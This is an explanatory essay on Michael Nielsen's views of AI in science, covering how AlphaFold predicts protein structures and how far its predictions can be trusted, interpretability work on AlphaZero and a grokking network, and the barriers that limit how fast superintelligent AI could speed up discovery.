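# Michael Nielsen on AI, scientific discovery and its risks

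## Nielsen's writings and his main case, AlphaFold

Michael Nielsen is a physicist and writer who helped found quantum computing and the open science movement. With Isaac Chuang he wrote the standard graduate textbook on quantum computing (2000). In *Reinventing Discovery* (2011) he argued that open collaboration online was changing how scientists work. His free online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2013) taught many programmers the methods behind today's artificial intelligence (AI). His *Projects timeline* lists 258 items. He is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit that funds science, and works on existential risks, tools for thought and metascience, the study of how people organise science and how it could work better.

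Nielsen discusses AI as a tool for scientific discovery most fully in *How is AI impacting science?*, a talk he gave at a metascience conference in Washington in May 2023. In notes from September 2023, he turned to the risks of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he defines as a system that quickly learns to far outperform intelligent humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Three essays discuss those risks further: *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (December 2024), *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal* (April 2025) and *Which Future?* (February 2026). In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Michael Nielsen – How science actually progresses*, he returned to the history of physics and what it implies for AI. The newer essays on his home page are about religious practice and moral imagination, not AI in science.

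### The protein problem

Proteins are molecules that carry out most of the tasks in living cells. For example, haemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood, and kinesins move cargo inside the cell. Each protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of about twenty kinds, and the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do.

Reading the order of a protein's amino acids costs a few cents at most, and public databases hold hundreds of millions of sequences. But a protein is typically a few nanometres across, and biologists routinely spend months finding the shape of a single one, using X-ray crystallography, cryo-electron microscopy or nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). After decades of this work, experiments covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction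 for the human proteome*, 2021).

Chemists had reason to think that the sequence alone usually determines the shape, so in principle a computer could replace those months of work. From the 1970s researchers tried to simulate the physics of folding, but found that even moderate-sized proteins needed too much computation and too exact a model of the forces. Others compared related proteins across species. Progress was slow, and it was hard to judge because modellers could pick their best results. In the 1990s one group at Johns Hopkins University announced that it had largely solved the problem when it had not.

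AlphaFold 2, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented in 2020, changed this. (From here on, "AlphaFold" means this second version.) In his talk, Nielsen called it "a concrete prototype for how artificial intelligence may impact discovery". It was the biggest success of AI in science up to then, and it raises concrete questions that will come up wherever scientists get an answer from a machine, about how to check the answer and whether people can learn general principles from it. He also asks what to expect of an explanation in the first place. Three years later, he still described AlphaFold to Patel as the signature success, though he gave most of the credit to the decades of experiments that produced its training data.

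### From sequence to structure

AlphaFold is a neural network with 93 million parameters, the adjustable numbers its behaviour depends on. A user supplies a protein's amino acid sequence. Before the network runs, standard tools search genetic databases for similar sequences, which probably belong to evolutionary relatives of the protein, such as the same molecule in another species. The software lines these sequences up position by position. It can also give the network a few structures of close relatives if experimenters have already determined them.

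The lined-up sequences contain indirect evidence about shape. Suppose that position 20 of a protein usually holds a positively charged amino acid and position 90 a negatively charged one, and that in species where position 20 has turned negative, position 90 has turned positive. Although the two positions are seventy places apart along the chain, they probably touch in the folded protein, so a change in one alone would have disrupted the shape and natural selection would have removed it. Biologists call this pattern of paired changes co-evolution. A few hundred such pairs would narrow down the fold considerably.

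*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network processes this material. Its main part keeps two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one for every pair of positions in the protein, and passes information back and forth between them through 48 successive blocks. The pair table must be geometrically consistent. If position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the designers built the table's updates around triangles of positions. A second part treats each amino acid as a rigid piece that can move and turn. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network shifts them step by step into a structure, then feeds the result back through the whole system several times to refine it. The network outputs the positions of all the atoms except hydrogen and a confidence score from 0 to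 100 for each amino acid.

Training determined the network's parameters. The network predicted structures for proteins whose shapes were already known, software measured the error, and gradient descent adjusted every parameter slightly to reduce it. The known structures came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined structures. Nielsen puts their number at about 170,000, minus a small fraction left out for technical reasons. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) give about 132,000 unique structures in *OpenFold*. DeepMind used only structures released by the end of April 2018, which probably accounts for most of the difference.

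Known structures were scarce, so the designers also used the more plentiful known sequences, in two ways. During training they hid or altered some of the amino acids in the related sequences and made the network predict the originals, much as developers train language models to fill gaps in text. This led the network to learn patterns of co-evolution without anyone specifying which correlations to look for. They also had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network on these together with the experimental data.

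### The competition of 2020

The evidence that convinced biologists came from CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction), a contest that has run every two years since 1994 because modellers' own claims were hard to trust. Organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters are about to determine, and entrants must submit their predictions before the experimental results become public.

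CASP's main score measures how closely a protein's predicted backbone matches the experimental one. Assessors calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 angstrom (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their experimental position, then within 2, 4 and 8 angstroms, and average the four percentages. For example, if a protein has 100 amino acids, with 70 within 1 angstrom, 85 within 2, 95 within 4 and 98 within 8, its score is (70 + 85 + 95 + 98) / 4 = 87.

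AlphaFold scored 87 in 2020 in the hardest category, proteins that resembled few known ones. Winners through the 2010s had typically scored between 30 and 50. Nielsen describes the 87 as roughly 87 percent of amino acids falling within a demanding threshold. This is a little generous, because in the invented example, which has the same score, 30 of the 100 amino acids are more than an angstrom out.

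AlphaFold's median backbone error over all categories was 0.96 angstroms, against 2.8 for the next best method. Jumper and colleagues computed both figures after excluding the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. This is a common precaution against flaws in the experimental structures, but it can also hide real mistakes. With side chains included, the error rose to 1.5 angstroms, against 3.5 for the next best method. In his notes, Nielsen mistakes the 1.5 figure for the error of the complete backbone. He was told that good experimental structures are often accurate to about 1 to 2 angstroms.

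John Moult, who co-founded CASP, called the result a solution to a problem that the field had been stuck on for nearly fifty years. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, a competitor, agreed, but only for the static structure of a protein. He added that honest people could disagree about the word "solution". In 2023 Nielsen judged that AlphaFold was a huge leap and that much remained to be done even on the basic problem.

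### How far to trust a prediction

DeepMind has since run AlphaFold on the sequences in the main public database and released about 215 million predicted structures, including nearly all the proteins of humans, mice, fruit flies and 45 other species. That is over a thousand times the number of structures AlphaFold learned from, and the predictions required no new measurements. Experimenters will only check a small fraction of them, so it matters a great deal whether the network has learned something general or merely memorized its examples.

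The blind contest is evidence that AlphaFold does more than store known structures, since the contest's answers were not in the archive. Jumper and colleagues found further evidence in a larger test on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than the training data and had no close relative in it. The median backbone error was 1.46 angstroms. They also found that the confidence score tracks real accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76 over more than 10,000 chains. AlphaFold is substantially less accurate when the search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and for proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other proteins.

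Nielsen relies on a more probing test, which used OpenFold, an open-source copy of AlphaFold built because DeepMind had not released the training code. *OpenProteinSet* reports that the two performed similarly on 90 protein domains from the next CASP, with average scores of 73.8 for OpenFold and 74.6 for AlphaFold (the targets were different, so the drop from 87 proves little). Because Ahdritz and colleagues could retrain OpenFold, they could remove training data and see what stopped working.

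In one set of runs, the team removed whole kinds of fold from the training data. A standard catalogue sorts protein domains into 1,385 topologies, according to how their parts are arranged and connected. The team set aside 100 topologies for testing and, in the most severe case, trained on 5% of the rest. In other runs, they trained on a random sample of protein chains. They scored each prediction from 0 to 1 by comparing the distances between its neighbouring parts with the true distances.

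| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| 5% of topologies (about 2,000 chains) | 0.57 |
| 1,000 random chains | 0.64 |
| 10,000 random chains | 0.81 |
| Full set, early in training | 0.83 |
| Full set, finished model | 0.90 |
| For comparison: AlphaFold 1, in CASP 2018 | 0.62 |

Nielsen, working from the 2022 version of the study, told his audience that a network trained without 95% of topologies still performed about as well as the first AlphaFold, that 1,000 structures were enough to do slightly better, and that 10,000 were enough to perform comparably to the full OpenFold. The first two claims hold up, although AlphaFold 1 was scored on different proteins. On the topologies set aside for testing, the network trained without them scored closer to 0.6. The third claim holds only for the early phase of training, and the finished model does clearly better than the one trained on 10,000 structures.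 Ahdritz and colleagues warn that the briefly trained networks had not learned rarer structural elements or the finer physics.

The runs do show that the network can roughly predict a fold it has never seen. In another experiment, the team trained one network almost entirely on proteins made of helices and another on proteins made of sheets, the two most common local patterns. Each scored around 0.7 or better on proteins containing both. The team's explanation is that the network learns more from small local patterns than from whole folds. But every network still received evolutionarily related sequences as input, and those sequences carry much of the structural information by themselves. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about proteins with no evolutionary record, such as ones designed from scratch. Nielsen found the 2023 literature on those and on mutated proteins "an exciting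 mess", with papers reporting success for one kind of mutation and failure for another.

### When the prediction disagrees with the experiment

Some of AlphaFold's worst results in 2020 were on structures determined by NMR, which measures signals from the atoms of a protein in solution. Either the predictions or the experimental structures were bad. Fowler and Williamson (2022) investigated which in *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR*. Mike Williamson had helped pioneer the use of NMR for protein structures.

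In one of the contest's cases, the experimental structure was at fault. The best prediction from any team scored only 45, while AlphaFold's median score across the contest was 92.4. The published structure turned out to be based on a list of signals that omitted many present in the recorded spectra. When the experimenters reanalysed the spectra using the predictions as a guide, they got a new structure very close to AlphaFold's. In another case, the NMR structure was better than AlphaFold's.

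Fowler and Williamson then compared AlphaFold predictions with NMR structures for 904 human proteins. Their test uses the raw NMR signals to estimate how rigid each stretch of a protein is, then checks whether the proposed structure would be rigid in the same places. On a scale from 0 to 200, AlphaFold's predictions scored 28 points higher on average. They scored at least 50 points higher for 273 proteins (30%), while the NMR structures did so for 22 (2%). For the other two-thirds, the difference was under 50 points. An NMR result is usually a set of about twenty alternative models, and against the best model in each set, AlphaFold's average lead shrank to 2 points.

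Nielsen cites the study as showing that AlphaFold's predictions are usually more accurate than NMR structures. This holds when they are compared with the average of each NMR set, but is too strong if the best structure in each set is used instead. The proteins on which NMR did better tended to be mobile, and AlphaFold's predictions for them often had low confidence scores. The study's test is open to the objection that the researchers devised it themselves and that it measures rigidity rather than the positions of atoms. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reaches a similar result by a different method. It checks predictions for small, fairly rigid proteins directly against NMR measurements, and finds that they fit as well as or better than structures that experts had built from the same data.

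Nielsen concludes from such cases that experimentally determined structures depend on a great deal of theory, although people speak of them as if someone had simply looked. Crystallographers must purify the protein, crystallize it, record how the crystal scatters X-rays, and infer the protein's shape from the pattern. The pattern lacks some of the information this requires, and crystallographers commonly make up for the loss by starting from a guess, often the known structure of a related protein. Nielsen compares this to astronomy, where what a telescope image shows depends on one's theory of light, and where a new understanding of how gravity bends light changed how astronomers interpreted images of distant galaxies. If AlphaFold or a successor turns out to be a better theory than the ones built into today's methods, scientists may come to believe its predictions over the "experimental"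 result. He expects the line between model and experiment to blur and the validation of AI answers to become a major topic for science and metascience.

This blurring is well under way in crystallography. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review from inside DeepMind, describes a test on 215 recent structures. The original experimenters had needed extra measurements for these structures, probably because they had no adequate starting guess. With an AlphaFold prediction as the guess, automated software found a solution in 208 cases. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* presents *Phenix* software that goes further by alternating between predicting the structure and fitting it to the data.

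AlphaFold's predictions are very good but still measurably less accurate than repeating the experiment. In the same DeepMind review, the predictions for those 215 structures differed from the published ones by a median of 1.0 angstrom, whereas two crystal structures of the same protein in different crystal forms typically differ by 0.6 angstroms. Experimental data are also still the test of a prediction. In the crystallographic work, a prediction succeeds only if it fits scattering data produced without AlphaFold, and in the disputed NMR case the decisive evidence was already in the spectra.

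Working biologists seem to treat AlphaFold's predictions as hypotheses. Several told Nielsen some version of "No-one would take an AlphaFold prediction as true on its own", but added that a prediction is an extremely helpful starting point and can save months. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) says that the predictions speed up experiments but don't replace them. *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* (Read, Baker and colleagues, 2023) calls AlphaFold's effect transformative and argues that experiments are still needed.

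### What later systems can and cannot do

A later version, AlphaFold-Multimer, predicts how several proteins fit together, and Kovalevskiy and colleagues list cases where laboratory tests later confirmed the predicted contact. Researchers who design new proteins use AlphaFold to discard unpromising candidates. In one study, doing this raised the success rate for proteins meant to bind a given target eightfold to thirtyfold. Nielsen wrote in February 2026 that AlphaFold and its successors predict structure well enough to be "becoming useful for design, despite significant limits".

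One of those limits concerns proteins with more than one shape. Some, called fold-switching proteins, rebuild part of their structure in response to signals in the cell. AlphaFold has sometimes produced both forms, but Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, trace part of that success to examples in its training data. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, from January 2026, reports a cleaner test, in which Bryant and Noé retrained the AlphaFold network without the alternative shapes in its training data. The new network predicted 57% of those shapes correctly. It succeeded mostly where the shapes differed by small or moderate movements and did poorly on large ones. It systematically failed on fold-switching proteins whose second form was not in its training data, and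 networks with other designs also do poorly on these proteins.

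## Whether a predictive model can count as scientific understanding

Scientists usually want a theory to explain a great deal with few adjustable parameters, not just to make predictions. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, can be written in a few equations and explains a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. AlphaFold has 93 million fitted parameters, and nobody can tell from them why a protein folds as it does. When Dwarkesh Patel asked Nielsen in April 2026 whether the two are really the same kind of thing, Nielsen gave three possible answers without committing to any.

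The conservative answer is that AlphaFold is a helpful model but not an explanation. Another is that it contains many small explanations, which researchers could extract through interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its answers. The answer Nielsen called most interesting is that such models are a new type of object. Perhaps people should take these models seriously as explanations because researchers can now manipulate them, for example by merging two models or distilling a large one into a smaller one that behaves similarly. He compared this to the history of very long equations. A physicist who arrived at a hundred-page equation in 1920 had to give up, but today software such as Mathematica can keep manipulating it and sometimes produce a simple result.

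The comparison is weaker than it looks because an equation shortened by algebra is as correct as the original, whereas a distilled network only approximates the network it came from. Nielsen admits that "we don't have the verbs yet" for working with these models. One listener, commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, accepted that the models are new objects to investigate but argued that they only describe, and that explanations have to come from the scientific disciplines. There is more evidence on whether people can extract explanations from a network, and for this Nielsen relies on two cases.

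### What chess players learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. DeepMind published ten of its games in December 2017 and 200 more a year later. In January 2019 Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan published *Game Changer*, a book that drew on many more games and on experiments DeepMind ran at their request. AlphaZero often gave up pawns and even pieces for a long-term initiative. It also pushed its h-pawn, at the edge of the board, towards the opponent's king.

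In his 2023 talk, Nielsen cited *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), in which Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta looked for changes in how the top ten players played in 2019. They found few, except in the world champion, Magnus Carlsen. He advanced his h-pawn early 333% more often with white and 175% more often with black. He played the Sicilian Defence in 45% of his games with black in 2019, up from under 10% in 2018. His two most common openings with white were ones he had not played the year before. He lost no classical games in 2019 and gained 37 rating points. None of the other nine players gained more than 6, and six lost points.

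These numbers are weak evidence on their own. They compare two seasons of one man's career, and a champion has other reasons to change openings, such as surprising his opponents. The nine other players could study the same games but changed much less. The 333% increase may also start from a small number of games. Even if Carlsen learned from a neural network, it may not have been AlphaZero, since Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine of the same type, was available from 2018.

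Carlsen's own testimony is better evidence. Michael Nielsen told Patel that he didn't think anyone had publicly confirmed the influence, but Carlsen had done so in June 2019, saying, "Yes, I have been influenced by my hero AlphaZero recently". *When Magnus met AlphaZero*, by the head of Carlsen's analytical team, Peter Heine Nielsen (2019), reports that Carlsen also credited the grandmaster Daniil Dubov.

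Peter Heine Nielsen connects particular moves by Carlsen to ideas in Sadler and Regan's *Game Changer*. Sadler and Regan had noticed from statistics that AlphaZero keeps more free squares around its king than traditional engines do. In a 2019 game against Levon Aronian, which ended in a draw, Carlsen castled on the side where his king looked unsafe by traditional standards but had four free squares, while Black's king had two. The idea of counting free squares comes close to an explanation extracted from a model, because it is short, general and usable by people. But Sadler and Regan got it from AlphaZero's games, not its network, and it describes how the program plays without showing why that works.

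It is also unclear whether such ideas have made the best players stronger. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compared over 11.6 million decisions by leading players and their opponents between 1985 and 2021 with the choices of a strong engine. Play improved fairly steadily over the period, and neural-network engines had no significant effect on the top players. But the study left out the first ten moves of every game, so it would have missed most changes in openings. The evidence from the board game Go is stronger. Bilalić and colleagues cite a natural experiment in which Korean players serving in the army, who had no access to the new engines, did not improve significantly while their peers did.

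In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that humans did not have, so they could not start from a list of known ones. Earlier work had found many human chess concepts in the network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game (McGrath and colleagues, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*).

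They started from AlphaZero's search instead. In any position, the program examines many continuations and chooses one. At each move along a continuation, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for another list, v, such that

v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(inferior line)

at every step, where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Many lists satisfy this, so they took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which makes most entries zero. They call such a v a concept. They kept only concepts that helped another AI program learn to play the relevant positions, and that contained information missing from human games.

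Four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions, then tried positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried further positions. They found AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. In one example, most players would capture a pawn with a rook to continue an attack on the king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board, a slow plan that is the only way to keep the advantage.

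Four players are a very small sample. A blogger on the chess site Lichess also doubts that the grandmasters were missing any concepts. He argues that strong players often know the idea behind a move but reject it because they miscalculate a variation. Even if the teaching worked, it worked by example. Schut and colleagues say the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying, and describe the one behind the queen retreat as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". The grandmasters may have gained a skill from the network, but they didn't learn a principle they could write down.

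### A network that learned to add

Nielsen's other case is a much smaller model, which researchers understand far better. In 2022 Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny relative of today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 30 wraps around to 17.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on only some of them. At first it memorised those and did very badly on the rest. Nanda and Lieberum kept training it on the same examples for much longer, and it became vastly better at the sums it hadn't trained on. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

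After weeks of reverse engineering, Nanda and Lieberum found that the network was adding with waves. One way to picture the method is as a dial with 113 marks. Move the hand x marks from the top, then y more, and it points to the answer, because going past the top takes off 113 automatically. The network uses several dials at once, and on dial k each unit moves the hand k marks. To test a possible answer z, it turns every dial back by z units and checks how close the hands come to the top. The score for z is the sum, over the dials, of

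cos(2πk(x + y − z)/113).

For 100 + 30 and z = 17, x + y − z is 113, which is a whole number of turns on every dial, so every cosine equals 1. A single dial would not be enough. On dial 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. But each dial has its near misses in different places, so adding the dials together separates them. Here are the scores with three dials, chosen for illustration:

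| Possible answer z | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.97 | −0.6 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.42 | −0.4 |
| 65 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 2.5 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 65 does. With two more dials, k = 41 and k = 42, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one only 2.6.

Nielsen was puzzled at first that the network ever switched to this method, since it already got its training examples right. The reason is that training reduces two things at once, the prediction error and a penalty on large weights (a network's weights are most of its parameters):

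loss = error + λ × (sum of the squared weights),

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Once the network has memorised its examples, the error is close to zero and the penalty is most of what remains. Memorising takes extra weight for every separate sum, while a few waves handle all 12,769. The wave method therefore gets the same accuracy at a lower cost, and gradient descent moves towards it. Nielsen calls this a mechanical version of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler of two adequate explanations.

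Experiments support this account. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that networks generalised later with a weaker penalty, and never did without a penalty or similar constraint. The wave method forms gradually, well before test results improve. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), results improve suddenly when the penalty removes the memorised solution, whose noise had been spoiling the answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that the penalty also removes waves the network doesn't need, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) finds that the penalty acts as a threshold for the wave structure to form.

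So a trained network can contain a complete, compact explanation that the people who trained it did not expect. This explanation extends to new cases, as a good theory should. *A Toy Model of Universality* shows that the wave method is one instance of a more general algorithm that networks learn for other mathematical operations. But modular addition is an unusually easy case, because it has an exact, short rule and mathematicians already knew the theory of waves that Nanda and Lieberum needed to recognise it. Even so, the work took weeks for a tiny network, and Nanda and colleagues say that larger models would need automated methods.

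Nielsen wonders whether researchers could one day put similar pressure on a system like AlphaFold and discover basic principles of protein structure. He says nobody knows whether a simple set of principles exists. Small weights are only a rough stand-in for simplicity, and a penalty on large weights can't produce a simple rule if no simple rule fits the data. The OpenFold experiments suggested that the network learns from many small local patterns, which points towards many modest regularities rather than a single law.

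### Inside protein and genome models

In 2023 Nielsen knew only of casual attempts to look inside AlphaFold, and three years later he still did not know how much progress anyone had made. Since 2023, researchers have learned more about related models. In *InterPLM* (2025), Elana Simon and James Zou studied ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Thousands of these features corresponded to things biologists recognise, such as binding sites and structural motifs. A few pointed to motifs that were missing from a protein database's labels.

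Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) used the same technique on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all the main branches of life. They found features that mark the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and others that correspond to elements of protein structure, although the model was trained only on DNA sequences.

*Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold* (2026) comes closest to what Nielsen hoped for. ESMFold predicts protein structures, and the core of its network resembles AlphaFold's. The researchers traced how it folds a hairpin, two neighbouring strands joined by a tight turn. Early blocks of the network pass chemical properties such as electric charge into a table of amino acid pairs, and later blocks build up information about distances. Altering these internal signals changed the predicted structure, so the signals help produce the fold.

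This is progress towards understanding the models, but it has mostly recovered biology that was already in the textbooks. That is partly because researchers usually identify a feature by matching it to existing labels, which would make a new principle the hardest thing for them to recognise.

### Would a network have found anything but epicycles?

Patel doubts that this kind of digging can lead to a new theory. He imagines a world in which people invented deep learning before modern astronomy. In 1500 they train a network on the movements of the planets and look inside. They find Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre and planets moving on epicycles, small circles whose centres travel around larger ones. When they look harder, they find another epicycle. In Patel's view, it took a single mind to see that a different arrangement made more sense.

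Nielsen replied that researchers could keep demanding simpler versions of the model, such as one with most of its success but little of its complexity. The complicated model would then be an early stage on the way to understanding. But, as Patel had already mentioned, Copernicus's Sun-centred system was at first less accurate than Ptolemy's, and it had more epicycles because Copernicus insisted on circular motion. Pressure for accuracy and simplicity would at that point have favoured Ptolemy.

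When Patel objected that gradient descent would not make such a switch, Nielsen discussed the shift from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's. In special relativity, no influence can travel faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance. If both were true, people could use gravity to send messages into the past, so Einstein knew he needed a new theory of gravity. He tried the simplest changes first, but they failed, and he went through some ugly intermediate versions before he reached general relativity.

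The reply shows that a beautiful theory can develop from clumsy ones, so a network's ugliness doesn't prove that it can't lead to a beautiful one. But the reply doesn't answer Patel's point about gradient descent, and may even strengthen it. Einstein saw that two explicit principles contradicted each other; he wasn't improving the fit to a set of measurements. A network fitted to planetary positions contains no statement that gravity acts instantly for anyone to challenge. An AI system that reasons about theories in words and equations could notice a contradiction between principles, but AlphaFold is not that kind of system.

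A 2025 experiment comes close to Patel's thought experiment. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict them well. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets and looked for the law of gravity that its answers implied. That law differed from Newton's and changed with the sample of solar systems they used.

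Orbital data covers only a narrow range of phenomena, though. Nielsen finds Newton's theory compelling largely because the same few ideas explain the planets, falling objects and the tides. A shared law would help a network trained on all of these more than one trained only on orbits, much as using the same few waves for every sum helped the addition network.

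## How far AI can speed up discovery

AI could speed up science even if nobody learns to extract theories from it. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen discusses how much an ASI could speed up science in terms of intellectual, resource and experimental barriers.

The intellectual barrier is that even an ASI may struggle to find the right ideas. Many problems in design and mathematics have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. For example, anyone can add up the length of a proposed route through a hundred cities, but no known method quickly finds a short enough route in every case. Nielsen expects an ASI to struggle with the hardest problems of this type, which computer scientists call NP-hard.

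The resource barrier is that some discoveries need expensive equipment. The physicists who looked for the Higgs boson, a particle predicted in the 1960s, were very clever but still had to build an enormous accelerator. Their intelligence probably led to better detectors, which reduced the cost but couldn't eliminate it.

Nielsen has most to say about the experimental barrier. Some people who worry about ASI have assumed that it could speed up every science just by thinking, while experienced scientists reply that intelligence doesn't remove the need for experiments. Nielsen thinks how much experiments are needed depends on the subject. Someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power still couldn't do much medicine, because the human body depends on contingent facts, things that could have turned out differently, such as the course of evolution. They might work out that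 DNA was possible, but they would have to look at real people to learn that we are built from it. Contingent facts also matter a great deal in climate science, psychology and astrophysics.

Thought alone can go much further where scientists have a very accurate theory. Nielsen's example is public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. Anyone can lock a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient has the private key that unlocks it. Cryptographers discovered this method in the 1970s without any new facts about the world, because the idea was implicit in the theory of computation from the 1930s. Nielsen calls such discoveries emergent phenomena, which follow from a known theory but are hard to foresee. He expects that existing theories contain many more, and that an ASI would find many of them.

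Higher-level laws can be very hard to deduce from basic ones. The Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, should determine how water behaves. But as far as Nielsen knew in 2023, physicists could not yet derive even the standard equations of fluid flow from it, let alone turbulence.

It is also unclear how much observation is enough. Nielsen wrote on Twitter that a superintelligence in 1800 couldn't have thought its way to nuclear weapons, because it would have needed many experiments before they seemed plausible. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the sun was enough to suggest that huge explosions were possible. Newton was so puzzled by what powered it that he resorted to imagining angels pushing comets into it. Nielsen accepts that very smart entities can sometimes deduce a lot from little evidence. But the sun runs on fusion, while the first atomic bombs split uranium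 and plutonium, and nothing about sunlight shows that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. Branwen's objection therefore applies much more to suspecting that such weapons are possible than to building one.

### The barriers in three cases

Nielsen did not choose the following cases, so the test is not his.

Mathematics needs no experiments, and AI has found new results there. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022) describes AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program that looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaTensor found one that takes 47, though it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. As Nielsen's rule would suggest, thought alone was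 enough to get past an intellectual barrier that had stood for over fifty years. But people had already posed the problem, so the result is weaker evidence about whether AI will find phenomena that nobody was looking for.

A search for new antibiotics needed experiments both before and after the computer's work. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes, Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules they had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*. They then used the network to search a library of about 6,000 drugs and drug candidates for others that might work against it. They tested 99 of the top-ranked molecules in the laboratory, and 51 stopped the bacteria from growing. One of these, halicin, also worked against infections in mice. The network greatly narrowed the search, but what a molecule does to a bacterium depends on contingent facts,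 and nearly half of the top predictions they tested were wrong.

Medical discovery still depends on observation, which takes time. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but still had to put it through clinical trials because no theory predicts reliably enough what the drug will do to sick people.

### AlphaFold and the need for data

Protein folding is a borderline case for Nielsen's rule. Physicists have an accurate theory of how atoms behave, but using it to simulate a fold took too much computation. AlphaFold succeeded by learning from experimental data instead.

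In his 2023 talk, Nielsen emphasised that AlphaFold had produced its 215 million predictions by "just thinking", with no additional experiments. In the 2026 Dwarkesh interview, he said that "AlphaFold really isn't about AI" and called it mainly a story of data acquisition. Biologists had spent decades and several billion dollars finding about 180,000 structures, and fitting a model to them was a tiny fraction of the total investment. The two descriptions are compatible, since the experiments came before training and the predictions after it. But the first suggests that other sciences mainly need better models, while the second suggests that they need decades of measurement first.

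The OpenFold tests suggest that the answer lies in between, since training on 10,000 random protein chains was enough to reach most of the finished model's accuracy. At the average cost implied by Nielsen's figures, 10,000 structures would cost hundreds of millions of dollars instead of billions. This probably understates how much data the network needed, because the sample came from an archive that decades of work had made diverse, and the network also used related sequences from genetic databases, another huge collection of measurements.

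After a 2023 talk by Nielsen, Evan Miyazono asked how useful AI would be for problems without a lot of clean data. Nielsen said he had recently become more optimistic. Many people had noticed that ChatGPT was much better at coding than GitHub Copilot, a specialised coding tool, and a common guess was that training on ordinary text had helped. He expected large models trained on text, images, code, genetic data and much else to apply what they learned in one field to neighbouring ones. Within a few years, they would be "surprisingly good at addressing messy problems with only a little prior data", and would gradually begin to outperform specialised systems.

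The forecast about messy problems has been fairly accurate. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse that proposes hypotheses and experiments and analyses the data. Robin found a possible drug for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease that blinds many older people, and did in hours what would normally take a team weeks or months. It used published papers and a few new experiments rather than a large, clean dataset about the disease. Blekhman also describes Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, which does similar work with several AI agents. The forecast about specialised systems has been less accurate, at least for protein structure, which biologists still predict with networks built for the purpose.

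### Where the bottleneck moves

Even if AI makes one kind of work much faster, discovery as a whole may speed up far less. Nielsen told Patel that scientists keep getting stuck in different places because they apply what has worked before. What remains is, by definition, the part where existing methods fail and "there's no crank you can turn". He sees something similar among his programmer friends, who can now build a prototype in three hours instead of three weeks but are short of good design ideas.

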